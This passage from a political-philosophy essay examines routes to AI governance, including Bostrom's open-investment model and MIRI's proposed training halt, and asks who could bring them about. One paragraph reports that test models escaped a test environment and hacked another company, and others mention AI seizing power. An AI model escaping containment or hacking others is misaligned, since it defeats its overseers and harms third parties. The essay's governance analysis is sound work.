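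The obvious counter-examples are again second-best problems. A perfectly just society is peaceful, but it doesn't follow that people may resist a despot only by peaceful means. A just world wouldn't need intelligence agencies to look for hidden data centres, though a treaty among countries that distrust each other might. Defenders usually answer that our means should respect the values behind the ideal. Barrett's redundancy objection then applies here too, because we can judge the means directly by those values.

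A subtler version starts from the severity of injustice. People are permitted to do more to resist a grave injustice than a slight one, and perhaps we can't tell how grave an injustice is without measuring how far it falls short of perfect justice. Barrett uses an "ideal shift test" to check this. The gap between a society and the ideal can widen because we discover that the society is worse than we thought or because we adopt a higher ideal. If severity were distance from the ideal, either change should affect what we are permitted to do in response.

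Suppose an engineer is deciding whether to leak safety results that her employer has hidden. If she learns that the company also hid evidence that its model had helped somebody attack a hospital, that may well make the leak permissible. But if she learns nothing new about the company, and instead reads some philosophy and concludes that in a perfectly just society everyone on earth would have an equal vote on what AI companies build, her company is now much further from her ideal. It would be strange if this gave her permission to leak anything.

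Rawls's view of protest looks like a counter-example. He thought that people in a "nearly just" society should protest without violence, while a deeply unjust one might justify more. Barrett replies that this is explained by whether peaceful protest can work, not by how near the society is to the ideal. Rawls counted a society as nearly just only if it was a constitutional democracy with free speech and a right to vote. Peaceful protest can work in such a society, so violence is unnecessary and usually does harm out of proportion to any good it achieves. The engineer can reason in the same way: she has little excuse for going to the press if a regulator would act on a confidential complaint, but more if no such regulator exists.

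The test also bears on how to acknowledge victims. Suppose a company's hiring system rejected every applicant from one ethnic group, and the company apologised for letting their prospects depend on something other than their own choices. The apology would be insulting, because by a demanding enough ideal the same is true of nearly everybody, including the people the company hired. Barrett suggests, as a rule of thumb, naming the lowest standard that somebody has violated, which here is that nobody should lose a job because of their ethnicity.

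Barrett offers all this tentatively, and his test works best for small shifts between similar ideals. Someone who goes from libertarian to socialist may come to see ordinary employment as exploitation, and so change her mind about which protests are justified. But she would do so because she now sees present injustices she hadn't seen before. Whether a method is permissible depends mostly on whether it is necessary, whether its harm is proportionate to the good it does, and whose rights it violates.

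### Who pays for the transition

Proportion depends on transition costs, and reformers are often vague about them. A transition can leave people worse off for years even if everybody gains in the end. Wright discussed this as a "transition trough", an idea he took from the political scientist Adam Przeworski. Suppose a reform leaves voters 3 units a year worse off for four years and then 5 units a year better off for good. The gains overtake the losses in the seventh year. If there is an election in the third year, voters will have had only losses, and the opposition can promise to restore the 3 units a year. Heavy early losses therefore make a route less accessible as well as less attractive.

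The total also leaves out how the losses are distributed. A ban on training large models might cause a modest average loss worldwide, while most of the loss falls on chip-makers' shareholders, a few cities, and patients waiting for a drug that AI would have helped to find. Governments can compensate some of these people, for example by buying chips at their market price, which treats the owners fairly and gives them less reason to block the ban. They can't compensate a patient who dies before the drug arrives, or someone who dies in an accident that a delay would have prevented. Nobody can identify the accident victims in advance, so they have no lobby.

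### A long route and a short one

Suppose one route leads to an end state worth 100 units and needs five steps, each with a 0.8 chance of success. Another leads to an end state worth only 60 but needs two such steps. (The units and chances are invented.) If all the steps have to succeed, and one success doesn't affect the chance of the next, then:

- long route: 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.328, so its expected value is 32.8
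- short route: 0.8² = 0.64, so its expected value is 38.4

The short route has the higher expected value, although its destination is much worse. If failure on the long route also does harm worth 20, perhaps because a half-built world body has taken powers away from national inspectors and can't use them, the long route's expected value falls to 32.8 − 0.672 × 20, or about 19.3.

The model is useful mainly because it makes people count the steps, and it leaves out at least three important things.

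First, partial success may be worth something. If every completed step on either route keeps a value of 10 when a later one fails, the long route is worth 43.3 and the short one 40.0. Second, effort can change the odds of a political step. A campaign that raised the chance of success at every step from 0.8 to 0.9 would make the long route worth 59.0 and the short one 48.6. The two routes are equal at about 0.84 per step, and the difference between 0.8 and 0.84 is again too small for anyone to estimate.

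| Assumption | Long route | Short route |
|---|---|---|
| As first stated | 32.8 | 38.4 |
| Failure on the long route costs 20 | 19.3 | 38.4 |
| Each completed step keeps a value of 10 | 43.3 | 40.0 |
| Effort raises every chance to 0.9 | 59.0 | 48.6 |

Third, reformers don't have to fix all the steps in advance. Suppose both routes begin with the same two steps, perhaps a register of large data centres and a treaty on inspecting them. Reformers can then stop at the end state worth 60 or go on. The three remaining steps are, as far as they now know, equally likely to have a 0.9 or a 0.7 chance of success each, and they will learn which before they choose. At 0.9 going on is worth 72.9, so they go on. At 0.7 it is worth 34.3, so they stop and keep their 60. The whole plan is now worth 0.64 × (0.5 × 72.9 + 0.5 × 60) ≈ 42.5, which is more than either route was worth at the start. This is a further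 reason to prefer first steps that several plans share, though the calculation assumes that reformers will be able to stop.

### Open Global Investment

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes a route that begins almost exactly where we are. Companies would go on developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), and people all over the world could buy shares in them. In the latest version of the paper, from August 2025, the main provisions are these:

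- One publicly traded company, or several, leads the work. Foreigners may buy shares, including the governments of rival powers, perhaps up to 20% for any one country.
- Different classes of share might carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes. Only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI might be able to buy the stronger ones, and founders might hold the strongest.
- The host government, probably the United States, regulates the company and can stop it from developing more advanced models until it meets safety standards.
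- The host government also promises not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell.

Bostrom wants to make this last promise hard to break. The company could put data centres in several countries. It could also give a group of countries cryptographic keys, so that its American data centres run only while enough of those countries keep sending a signal.

Bostrom acknowledges that the model isn't the fairest conceivable. He compares it with an American government project using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and nearly 1 when one person has everything. The government project scores about 0.96 even if all Americans have equal stakes in it, because the other 95.8% of humanity has none. Share ownership around the world scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, which is an improvement only on a very unequal alternative, and a farmer in Malawi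 without savings gets no vote under either. Bostrom replies that governments and charities could buy shares for poor people, and that the model should be compared with realistic options.

The route is short because the present already resembles the model. A company could start under ordinary corporate law, governments could add pledges of support, and a treaty could strengthen the arrangement if one ever becomes possible. Bostrom intends the model for the period before full superintelligence, not as an end state, when he hopes that people will see more clearly what they need and have very capable AI advisers to help them. Even the early steps aren't guaranteed, since several of the leading developers were private when he wrote. He lists their reasons for staying private, which include keeping secrets from competitors, keeping founders in control, and avoiding the awkwardness of telling Wall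 Street analysts that the company gave up billions because its models had a 40% chance of being conscious.

The hardest step is making a believable promise not to seize the company. Bostrom argues on legal grounds that this is possible. A later act of Congress can override a treaty, leaving foreign governments no remedy in American courts. For example, the United States and Britain agreed during the Second World War to keep sharing nuclear technology afterward, but Congress cut Britain off in 1946. By contrast, the Fifth Amendment protects private property, including American shares owned by foreigners, by requiring due process and fair compensation. Bostrom mentions exceptions, such as the government's cancelling of gold clauses in contracts during the Depression and the losses of Japanese Americans whom it interned in 1942. These exceptions are rare, as he says, but they happened in emergencies,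 and the government could easily treat the arrival of AGI as one.

In the comments on *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, a reader called the plan a non-starter for foreign governments because the United States under Trump couldn't credibly guarantee anything. Bostrom replied that investors still lend to the American government for thirty years at interest rates that aren't very high by historical standards. This is some evidence that the United States can make credible guarantees, but foreign shareholders in an AGI company would have to trust the government to leave alone the most powerful technology it has ever had within reach, which is different from trusting it to repay a debt.

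The summary *Open global investment comparisons and critique* sorts objections to the model into three kinds: that it won't work, that it won't do enough, and that it will have bad side effects. The best-known objection of the third kind came from Wei Dai, who had turned down an early chance to invest in the AI company Anthropic because he didn't want to add to the risk of catastrophe. He objected that the model would enormously reward founders and early investors for increasing that risk. Bostrom answered that there should be a presumption against confiscating what people earned under the existing rules, and that governments could still tax the largest fortunes more heavily, as long as the rates didn't approach 100%.

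For anyone judging the model as a transition, a more serious objection is that it might never end. Another commenter argued that if the company became the most valuable organisation in history, its owners would be able to block whatever reforms people later found they needed. Bostrom's hope for wise advisers doesn't fully answer this, because shareholders can ignore good advice. His safeguards may even make the problem worse. He wants powerful people in many countries to own shares so that they will resist expropriation, but they would have the same reason to resist a regulator who wants to halt the company's work for ten years. A defender of the model could propose writing the power to halt into the terms of the shares from the beginning, so that investors know what they are buying. That would probably lower the share price, but the loss is worth accepting if it makes the power effective.

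### An agreement to halt

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) Technical Governance Team want to stop the race that Bostrom would make more cooperative (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). Their premise, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts it, is that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. A weaker premise would also support the agreement, since Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable.

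The United States and China would lead a coalition through an Executive Council, which other powerful states might join later. The coalition would limit training by the total number of calculations it takes, measured in FLOP:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

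The upper limit is strict. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the limit. People could keep using existing models. To enforce the limits, the coalition would find the world's AI chips, track new ones, and allow no more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in any one place outside monitored facilities. It would also forbid research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect, and check on researchers through interviews and whistleblowers. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions, and the coalition would disrupt a dangerous project if it had to.

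The halt might last for decades, until developers can build superintelligence safely. The agreement is therefore a long transitional measure that leaves the end state open, although Scher and colleagues hope it can serve as an end goal for AI governance. The hardest question may be who decides when the halt ends. An Executive Council of two governments would have to agree that the danger had passed, and each might suspect the other of saying so because it was ready to resume development first.

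An earlier MIRI text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, distinguished easier laws that serve as stepping stones from harder proposals that address the core problem, and acknowledged having much more to say about the harder kind. The 2025 report adds a staged plan for moving from the present to the full agreement, and a list of steps that different actors could take at once. Locating the chips has to come early, because nobody can enforce a limit on training without knowing where they are. Few steps help much if only one country takes them. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere would gain perhaps a couple of years.

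The hardest step is getting both governments to want the agreement. Scher and colleagues said in 2025 that the political will didn't exist, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeated this when they published the agreement in conference proceedings in July. They think the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. In the terms used above, they claim that the agents would be likely to succeed if they tried, but concede that the agents are unlikely to try. They respond to the charge of unrealism by arguing that leaders may change their minds suddenly, perhaps after a frightening event, and will then need a draft ready to negotiate. They add that delay makes the task harder, because chips spread and better algorithms get more out of each one.

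In later posts, Abecassis presents the agreement as a defensive military coalition and cites former enemies who allied against an urgent common threat. These precedents support the agreement's accessibility, since they show that distrust needn't prevent an alliance, but they offer less support for its stability. Wartime allies often fall out once the danger has passed, as Bostrom's nuclear example illustrates, and a successful halt would make the danger look smaller every year.

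Critics also point to the agreement's drawbacks, many of which Scher and colleagues themselves list. It would give up useful AI, cost industry and investors money, end America's lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and open some paths to authoritarian rule. Scher and colleagues reply that racing towards superintelligence is more dangerous and carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. Whether the coalition may disrupt a project in a country that never signed depends on the tests of necessity and proportion. If the project had a real chance of killing everyone and sanctions had failed, it is hard to see why the country's lack of consent should settle the matter, when people elsewhere never consented to the risk. If the danger is much smaller than MIRI thinks, disrupting the project would be aggression.

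When a commenter accused Bostrom of helping to bring about extinction, he answered that the commenter's family would probably have a longer life expectancy with AGI than without it, even if the chance of aligning it, so that it acts as people intend, were quite small. For example, suppose a woman has 40 years left without AGI. If AGI arrives in 5 years, with a 10% chance of giving her another 1,000 years and a 90% chance of killing her immediately, her life expectancy is 5 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 105 years. (These numbers are invented too.) The commenter objected that this argument leaves out what it means for humanity to end, and that nobody may take such a bet on behalf of people who haven't agreed to it. The arithmetic is correct, but it counts only people now alive and compares AGI soon with no AGI ever, whereas under the agreement AGI would come later. An 80-year-old may well die before then,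 but her granddaughter's life expectancy would be much higher if a twenty-year delay raised the chance of success from 10% to 50%.

### Judging both in the same world

A fair comparison of proposals assumes the same amount of goodwill for each. Bostrom warns against the easy mistake of judging one proposal in today's politics and another in a world where everybody has become reasonable. He considers a single joint project that would replace all national ones, and says that a change large enough to make the great powers accept it might also make them stand down in favour of one open company.

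In the politics of 2025, some of Bostrom's steps were possible, but the central step of MIRI's agreement was not. If a disaster frightened both Washington and Beijing, the agreement would become possible, as would a stronger version of Bostrom's model in which China buys shares and slows down its own projects. The choice between them would then depend mainly on how hard it is to align a superintelligence. Bostrom told the commenter that he thought AI was more likely to be aligned than shut down, and he accepts that people who want to stop AGI altogether should look elsewhere. He also said that all the governance models share the worry that an AI might seize power on its own initiative. A member of MIRI's team replied that a halt deals with this worry directly, because nobody builds the AI.

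The order also matters. If governments start with a halt, they can still sell shares later. But if they start with open investment and discover in five years that alignment is much harder than they had hoped, they will have to impose a halt on companies that pension funds and foreign governments own. They could prepare for this by registering large stocks of chips now and by telling every investor in advance that a regulator may stop the work without compensation.

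## Identifying the agents of change

Both routes need somebody to start them. MIRI's agreement needs the support of two governments that don't yet want it. Bostrom's model needs companies willing to sell shares to the world and a government willing to promise not to seize them. So a planner who has compared the futures, chosen an aim and checked the steps still has to find people with the power to get her proposal adopted and a reason to use that power.

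### The complaint against the utopian socialists

Marx and Engels, in *Manifesto of the Communist Party* (1848), accused an earlier generation of socialists of neglecting the question of who would bring about change. Henri de Saint-Simon, Charles Fourier and Robert Owen had drawn up detailed plans for a better society. According to Marx and Engels, such planners "habitually appeal to society at large, without the distinction of class", and preferably to the ruling class, because they assume that anybody who understands the plan will want it. Their followers needed money for model communities, so they ended up appealing to "the feelings and purses of the bourgeois". The planners pitied industrial workers as the class that suffered most, but didn't expect them to do anything about it. Engels later added that all three founders claimed to free all of humanity at once rather than any one class.

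One can accept this complaint and still write blueprints. Leopold, in *Marx, Engels, and Some (Non-Foundational) Arguments against Utopian Socialism*, points out that someone might think both that only workers can bring about socialism and that workers need a plan, as the later utopians Étienne Cabet and Wilhelm Weitling did. The complaint doesn't fit Saint-Simon very well either. He expected manufacturers and bankers to lead, but he gave wage workers a supporting role and wrote late in life that they no longer needed special supervision. Leopold worries more about the opposite mistake. Marx and Engels urged people to transform society while discouraging them from working out what to build, and he suspects that this contributed to some of the disasters of the twentieth century.

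Marxists saw the industrial working class as the agent of change because they thought it had both the power and the motivation to bring about socialism. According to the philosopher G. A. Cohen's later analysis, they believed that the workers were the majority, produced society's wealth, were exploited and were in need. On this view, people with all four characteristics would have nothing to lose from a revolution, and would be able and willing to make one.

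No single group continued to have all of these characteristics. Revolutionaries who called themselves Marxists took power mainly in agricultural countries such as Russia and China. In the rich industrial countries, workers used unions and elections to win pensions, higher wages and shorter hours, so they had plenty to lose. *Radical Philosophy*'s essay *Analytical Marxism* reports that English-speaking academics concluded that the working class "has a good deal more to lose than its chains". The people in greatest need were often unemployed or lived in poor countries, and they couldn't stop production by striking. Workers in the rich countries did change society a great deal, but they lost their motive to continue before they reached the end state that Marx and Engels had in mind.

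### How diagnosis, remedy and agent depend on each other

Non-ideal theorists usually set themselves three tasks: to identify an injustice, to diagnose its causes with the help of social science, and to propose remedies that are permissible and might work. Laurence (2019), in *The Question of the Agent of Change*, argues that theorists cannot sensibly leave the question of who could bring about the remedy until last, because it is closely connected to both the diagnosis and the choice of remedy.

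If AI companies kept releasing systems that fail their own safety tests, the solution would depend on the cause. If managers don't understand the results, safety researchers could solve the problem by explaining them. If managers understand but investors punish any delay, the remedy has to come from somebody who can overrule investors or change their minds, such as a legislature or a group of large pension funds. Diagnosing a problem means finding out who keeps it going and who suffers from it, which provides most of a list of opponents and allies.

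The choice of agent also affects the remedy. A government could enact a law that needs five hundred inspectors. A trade union can't pass a law, but it could bargain for a contract that lets engineers refuse to work on a system that failed its tests. Thinking about agents sometimes improves the diagnosis too. Competition may be the correct explanation for the early releases, but nobody can abolish competition. A more precise explanation is that no company can check whether its rivals run the same tests, which is a problem an auditor could fix.

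Laurence criticises two habits that come from ignoring these connections. One is the technocratic habit of giving neutral advice about what "we" must do. Someone who writes "we must slow down AI" may be addressing the head of a company, a senator and a nurse in Nairobi, who can do very different things about it, and one of whom may be causing the problem. The other habit is to treat non-ideal theory as a list of duties. For example, if companies fail in their duty to test their systems, governments have a duty to make them do so, and if governments fail too, citizens have a duty to complain. The list may be correct, but readers don't learn from it how any of this might come about. Laurence thinks that people with either habit lose sight of what makes political philosophy practical.

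In *Agents of Change* (2021), Laurence goes further and says that the philosopher's task isn't complete until she has asked what is to be done and deliberated about the answer with the agents of change. So she has to talk to the pension funds, not just name them in the last paragraph of a report, and they may tell her that their trustees would never allow what she proposes.

The book places this argument inside a defence of Rawls. Laurence thinks that Rawls conflated two ideas of ideal theory, one that imagines perfect compliance and one that treats a just society as a practical goal. He keeps only the second. Wiens (2022), reviewing the book in *Laurence, Agents of Change*, found the chapter on agents one of the most illuminating, but objected that Laurence's view is "utopian in name only". Critics of ideal theory already accept practical goals, such as Elizabeth Anderson's goal of a racially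 integrated democracy. They reject the demand that the goal be an ideal society, and Wiens finds nothing in Laurence's arguments to show that it must be. Laurence also lets his goal include any wrongdoing that a just society could contain. The critics can accept this too, depending on where he sets the limit, but he says only that it falls where the society would stop being just.

Wiens seems right about this, but the objection doesn't weaken the argument about agents and may even make it more widely useful. If the argument doesn't depend on an ideal, it applies both to someone who aims at viatopia and to someone who only wants fewer accidents.

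### Acting, and getting others to act

The most obvious agent for a large reform is a state. In "Agents of Justice" (2001), Onora O'Neill distinguished primary agents of justice, who can decide how a society puts principles of justice into practice and can give others powers and tasks, from secondary agents, who contribute mostly by doing what the primary agents require. A government that writes an inspection law is a primary agent, and a company that admits the inspectors is a secondary one. But O'Neill thought the distinction weakens where states are weak or unjust, because other organisations may then be more capable than the state and can do more than follow its rules. For example, if a small country's hospitals all run on a foreign company's AI system, the company probably knows more about the risks than the health ministry does. O'Neill advised looking at what agents can do rather than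 at their official roles.

In a 2014 article on climate change, Simon Caney distinguished first-order responsibilities, such as cutting one's own emissions, from second-order responsibilities to get others to meet theirs by enforcing rules, offering incentives, removing obstacles or changing social norms. Caney assigned the second-order responsibilities to those with the power to carry them out. For AI, they include many organisations that never train a model. An insurer can refuse to cover a data centre that has not been inspected, and a chip-maker can refuse to supply a developer that hides its test results.

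Some agents start with hardly any power. In *Global Justice and Avant-Garde Political Agency* (2012), Lea Ypi borrowed the idea of an avant-garde from art to describe people who find a new purpose for existing institutions and try to persuade their fellow citizens of it. She thought they should work largely within states, because there people can turn a new idea into law and stay motivated to obey it. The early campaigners against the slave trade fit this description, and so might a few engineers and lawyers who persuaded the public that releasing an untested AI system is like selling an untested drug. Nobody appoints an avant-garde, so its claim to speak for others depends on whether it persuades them.

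Wright found this part of his programme the hardest. He had spent decades designing alternatives to capitalism, but in the last chapter of *How to Be an Anticapitalist in the Twenty-First Century* (2019) he admitted that he did not really know where the collective actors would come from. He could only describe what creating them would involve. People need a shared identity to trust each other, interests to define their goals, and values to connect groups whose interests differ. They also need time for collective action, but jobs and families take up most of it.

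AI makes the agents of change harder to identify because the people it affects, including illustrators, patients, schoolchildren and soldiers, have almost nothing else in common. Everyone affected by AI should have a say, but "everyone affected by AI" is almost as vague as "society at large" when the question is who will act.

### Three roles in one open letter

The agent of change is easily confused with the addressee, the person or body a proposal is directed to, and with the implementing actor, the body that would carry it out. An open letter from July 2026 shows why the difference matters.

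That month OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped from a test environment and hacked another company. The following week more than a thousand employees of the largest AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. Industry, government and society might need the option to buy time. But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and no tools exist for slowing everyone down together. The signatories asked the US government to back an international effort to create such tools, both technical and political, so that people could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

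The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the number of people who signed the letter on the first day, 28 July. The letter's site later listed 1,171, and the software developer Simon Willison recorded 1,324 in early August. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

| Role | Who fills it |
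|---|---|
| Author | Employees of AI companies, with organising help from two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI |
| Addressee | The US government |
| Implementing actor | Not named, but presumably whoever ran the international effort, and later the companies that had to slow down |
| Agent of change | Not named: whoever can get the US government to act |

The agent of change can be someone other than the addressee. The US government, the addressee here, clearly has the power to lead such an effort, but if it already wanted to, nobody would have needed to write to it. Somebody else has to give it a motive. The signatories might do this by refusing to work, their employers by lobbying, or voters by punishing politicians who do nothing.

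The signatories may also have been trying to influence each other. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He also wanted the companies to start designing those mechanisms before the government got involved. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on superintelligence, which had more than 50,000 signatories according to the AI Safety Newsletter, was an appeal to the world in general.

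The companies responded quickly. Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic made supportive statements and that Meta declined to comment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

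The U.S. government, which the signatories addressed, did less. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, to be held by November. By late November President Trump was promising to oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* also describes an understanding between Trump and Xi Jinping that humans must always be involved in military decisions, though neither government put it in writing. The dialogue could grow into the effort that the signatories wanted, but so far the government has not visibly acted on pacing.

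### Assessing a candidate

A planner can put the same questions to each possible agent.

1. What exactly is the change, and what is stopping it?
2. Power: what could this agent do about the obstacle, and how easily could others replace it or get round it?
3. Motive: what would it gain or lose, and would its motive last until the change was complete?
4. Coordination: how many people or organisations have to act together, and what happens to those who act first?
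5. Legitimacy: what entitles it to do this, and who can stop it if it goes wrong?

A candidate that scores near zero on one question can't make up for it with high scores on the others. A company with enormous power is no use if it has no motive to act, and the same is true of a village that is desperate for change but powerless. The planner should therefore find the question on which each candidate does worst and ask who could help with it, since a coalition may succeed where none of its members would alone.

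Questions three and four are easy to confuse. Suppose two AI companies can each slow down or race, and each values the outcomes as follows, using invented numbers.

| | The other slows | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| This company slows | 3 | 0 |
| This company races | 4 | 1 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. If a government fines each company 2 units for racing, racing is worth 2 if the other company slows down and −1 if it races, and slowing down becomes better in both cases. So each company has a motive to lobby for a fine on both of them, even though neither has a motive to slow down alone.

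An executive who signs a letter asking for collective limits while his own company races ahead may therefore be sincere, though he may not be. A company that expected to win the race outright might value racing alone at 10, and then a fine of 2 wouldn't deter it.

### Five candidates for a limit on automated research

The table shows ratings for five possible agents of one change, an enforceable limit on how fast companies automate AI research. The ratings are judgements, and others might rate the agents differently.

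| Candidate | Power | Motive | Ability to coordinate | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments of the US and China | High | Mixed | Poor with each other | Good at home (less so in China), weak abroad |
| AI companies | High | They want limits on rivals | Poor without an enforcer | Weak |
| Their employees | High for now | Mixed | Fairly good | Weak |
| The wider public | High at elections | Widespread but vague | Slow | Best at home |
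| International bodies | Borrowed from states | Fairly strong | Depends on members | Widest |

Governments can pass laws and control chip exports, so a planner will usually need at least one of them, but may not need two. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely by learning from American models, using methods that American companies have already proved, and sometimes stealing secrets. If American companies held back each model for six more months, Chinese companies would also have to wait longer to learn from it. The article concludes that the United States could regulate alone and still keep much of its lead. This is more hopeful than MIRI's estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months, but the two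 don't really conflict, because slower American progress would also slow Chinese developers, who could still overtake American developers if the Americans stopped altogether.

An agent's legitimacy needs checking even when the agent is an elected government. In October 2026 the Trump administration had a framework for AI models, which *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes as a de facto licensing system. The administration hadn't published the framework, so the public couldn't know which models it covered.

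AI companies could impose the limit on themselves at any time if they all agreed to. *Viatopia and Buy-In* (Arel, 2025), one of the few attempts to identify who might support a long-run aim for AI, counts them among the most likely allies. Arel asks what AI labs, governments and the general public could each do for viatopia, and how someone might make it appealing to them. His case for the labs rests largely on the ideals their leaders have professed, including the principles for beneficial AI that many of them signed in 2017. He admits that these statements may be "safety washing", and that competition may have pushed the labs away from their ideals, but he hopes they will return to them once they have built aligned AI.

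That is when they would need outside support least. A company's professed ideals are some evidence of its motives, but what it has given up for them is better evidence. Arel does list obstacles, including rival groups with other goals and people who don't want to change their values. His map would be more useful if he also asked who has to move first and treated the labs' employees as a separate group, because they can want something their employers don't.

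Employees can change a company's decisions. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon after thousands of its staff objected. In 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the board brought Altman back as chief executive, and he returned within days. The second case is also a reason for caution, because many of those employees owned stakes in OpenAI that the crisis put at risk.

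Acting first is the hard part of collective action. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how much can depend on one person. For example, a hundred engineers might be thinking of refusing to work on a system. One will refuse whatever happens, another will refuse once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to ninety-nine, so all hundred end up refusing. But if the second engineer waits for two people instead of one, the first refuses alone, even though the group's opinions are almost exactly the same.

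A public list of names helps because it lets people see how many others are ready. In 2024 only 13 current and former employees signed a letter asking AI companies to accept criticism about risks, and six of them stayed anonymous. The Hill reports that they complained that confidentiality agreements prevented them from speaking out. *Pacing the Frontier* got nearly a hundred times as many signatures in 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, attributes this partly to careful wording. The 2026 signatories ask for preparations rather than an immediate slowdown, and for "pacing" rather than a pause, and they don't spell out the worst dangers.

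The drawback of such wording is that the signatories agree on less. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, one signatory from Google thinks that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but would rather have a plan than panic. Signing also takes little courage when your chief executive has signed the letter or your company helped to write it. So although the letter is good evidence that employees want the option of slowing down, it is weak evidence that they would defy an employer who refused to.

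The wider public has the best claim to decide, and in November 2026 American voters seemed to want to. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Members of both parties in the House of Representatives then formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation, and one Democrat was reportedly rewriting a bill to require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. This is closer to what the letter's signatories wanted than anything the White House had announced. But the poll combined AI and data centres, and a voter angry about her electricity bill may have no opinion on automated research. Elections also settle hundreds of questions at once, years apart, so the public is probably better at making a government act than at choosing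 the policy.

International bodies represent the most people, including those who can't vote in any country that has a large AI company. But they depend on their members for money and enforcement, and each permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto its resolutions. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites around the world because states agreed to create it in the 1950s, after President Eisenhower proposed it. A world body for AI would also need states to create and support it. It is a natural implementing actor, but others would have to campaign for its creation.

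### When the most capable agent is the source of the problem

The two most powerful candidates for bringing about this change are also the ones the limit is meant to restrain. Companies are automating the research, and governments, fearing one another, encourage them to do it faster. Other industries have a similar problem, since polluters also know the most about their own factories. But the overlap is unusually complete in AI, because the people who understand the most capable systems mostly work for the companies that build them, and few outsiders can judge what they say.

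Marx and Engels would have advised against relying on such agents at all, which seems too strict. The payoffs above show that someone can be part of a problem and sincerely want a rule that would end it. A planner who refuses help from everyone with a stake in AI may be left with people who can't enforce anything.

Still, an agent of this kind will tend to support the version of the reform that hurts it least. A large company might welcome an expensive licence because its smaller rivals couldn't afford one. A government might accept limits on commercial AI but exempt its own military projects. OpenAI helped to word a request for limits on companies like itself. This needn't be sinister, since a company knows which limits are workable, but the planner should ask what the request would have contained without OpenAI's help.

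She can test a powerful ally's motive by finding a point where the reform would hurt the ally more than its rivals and seeing whether the ally still agrees. She can also have people with different interests do the checking, and Caney's second-order agents are useful for this. An insurer who has to pay for accidents has no reason to be lenient about inspections, even if the company being inspected wrote the first draft of the rules.

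### Leverage that AI may take away

The other difficulty is that AI may weaken an agent before the change is complete. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., January 2025) describes how this could happen. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and both need people to do the thinking. If AI systems can do these things more cheaply, institutions will need people less and be under much less pressure to treat them well. This could happen without a coup or an AI rebellion. The losses can also reinforce each other, since companies that no longer depend on workers can spend their profits on changing the laws that protected those workers.

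Strikes put less pressure on a company when AI systems can carry on the work. Suppose a company produces 100 units of value a day, and meeting the strikers' demands would cost it 30. If the strikers do 90% of the work, the company loses 90 each day they strike and has a strong reason to settle. But if AI systems do 90% of the work and carry on during the strike, the company loses only 10 a day and can wait.

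However, workers' leverage also depends on which tasks they do. If the remaining 10% of the work includes a task that no machine can do and everything else depends on, a strike can still stop all of the company's work. A few hundred air traffic controllers, for example, can stop most of a country's flights. Some groups may therefore gain leverage for a while as AI takes over the work around them, then lose it abruptly when AI can do the last task too.

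People who lose their leverage as workers might still have enough power as voters. Pensioners have no labour to withhold, but in many democracies they do rather well out of elections. Goldstein and Salib rely on the same kind of power when they reply that voters could tax or even expropriate the owners of AI. But pensioners live in states that still depend on working people, most of whom have parents and expect to grow old. Nobody has seen what happens to the vote when a government can do without nearly all of its citizens.

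In a follow-up essay in February 2025, Kulveit compared many replies he had heard to a shell game. When he says that people will lose economic power, someone answers that the state will protect them, and when he asks what will keep the state on their side, the answer is economic power or culture. Each answer might be right if the other parts of society stayed as they are, but he argues that they may all change together. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), share the worry about incentives and propose spreading AI tools that make individuals more productive, so that employers and governments keep needing people. That could help as long as a person with an AI system does better work than the system alone.

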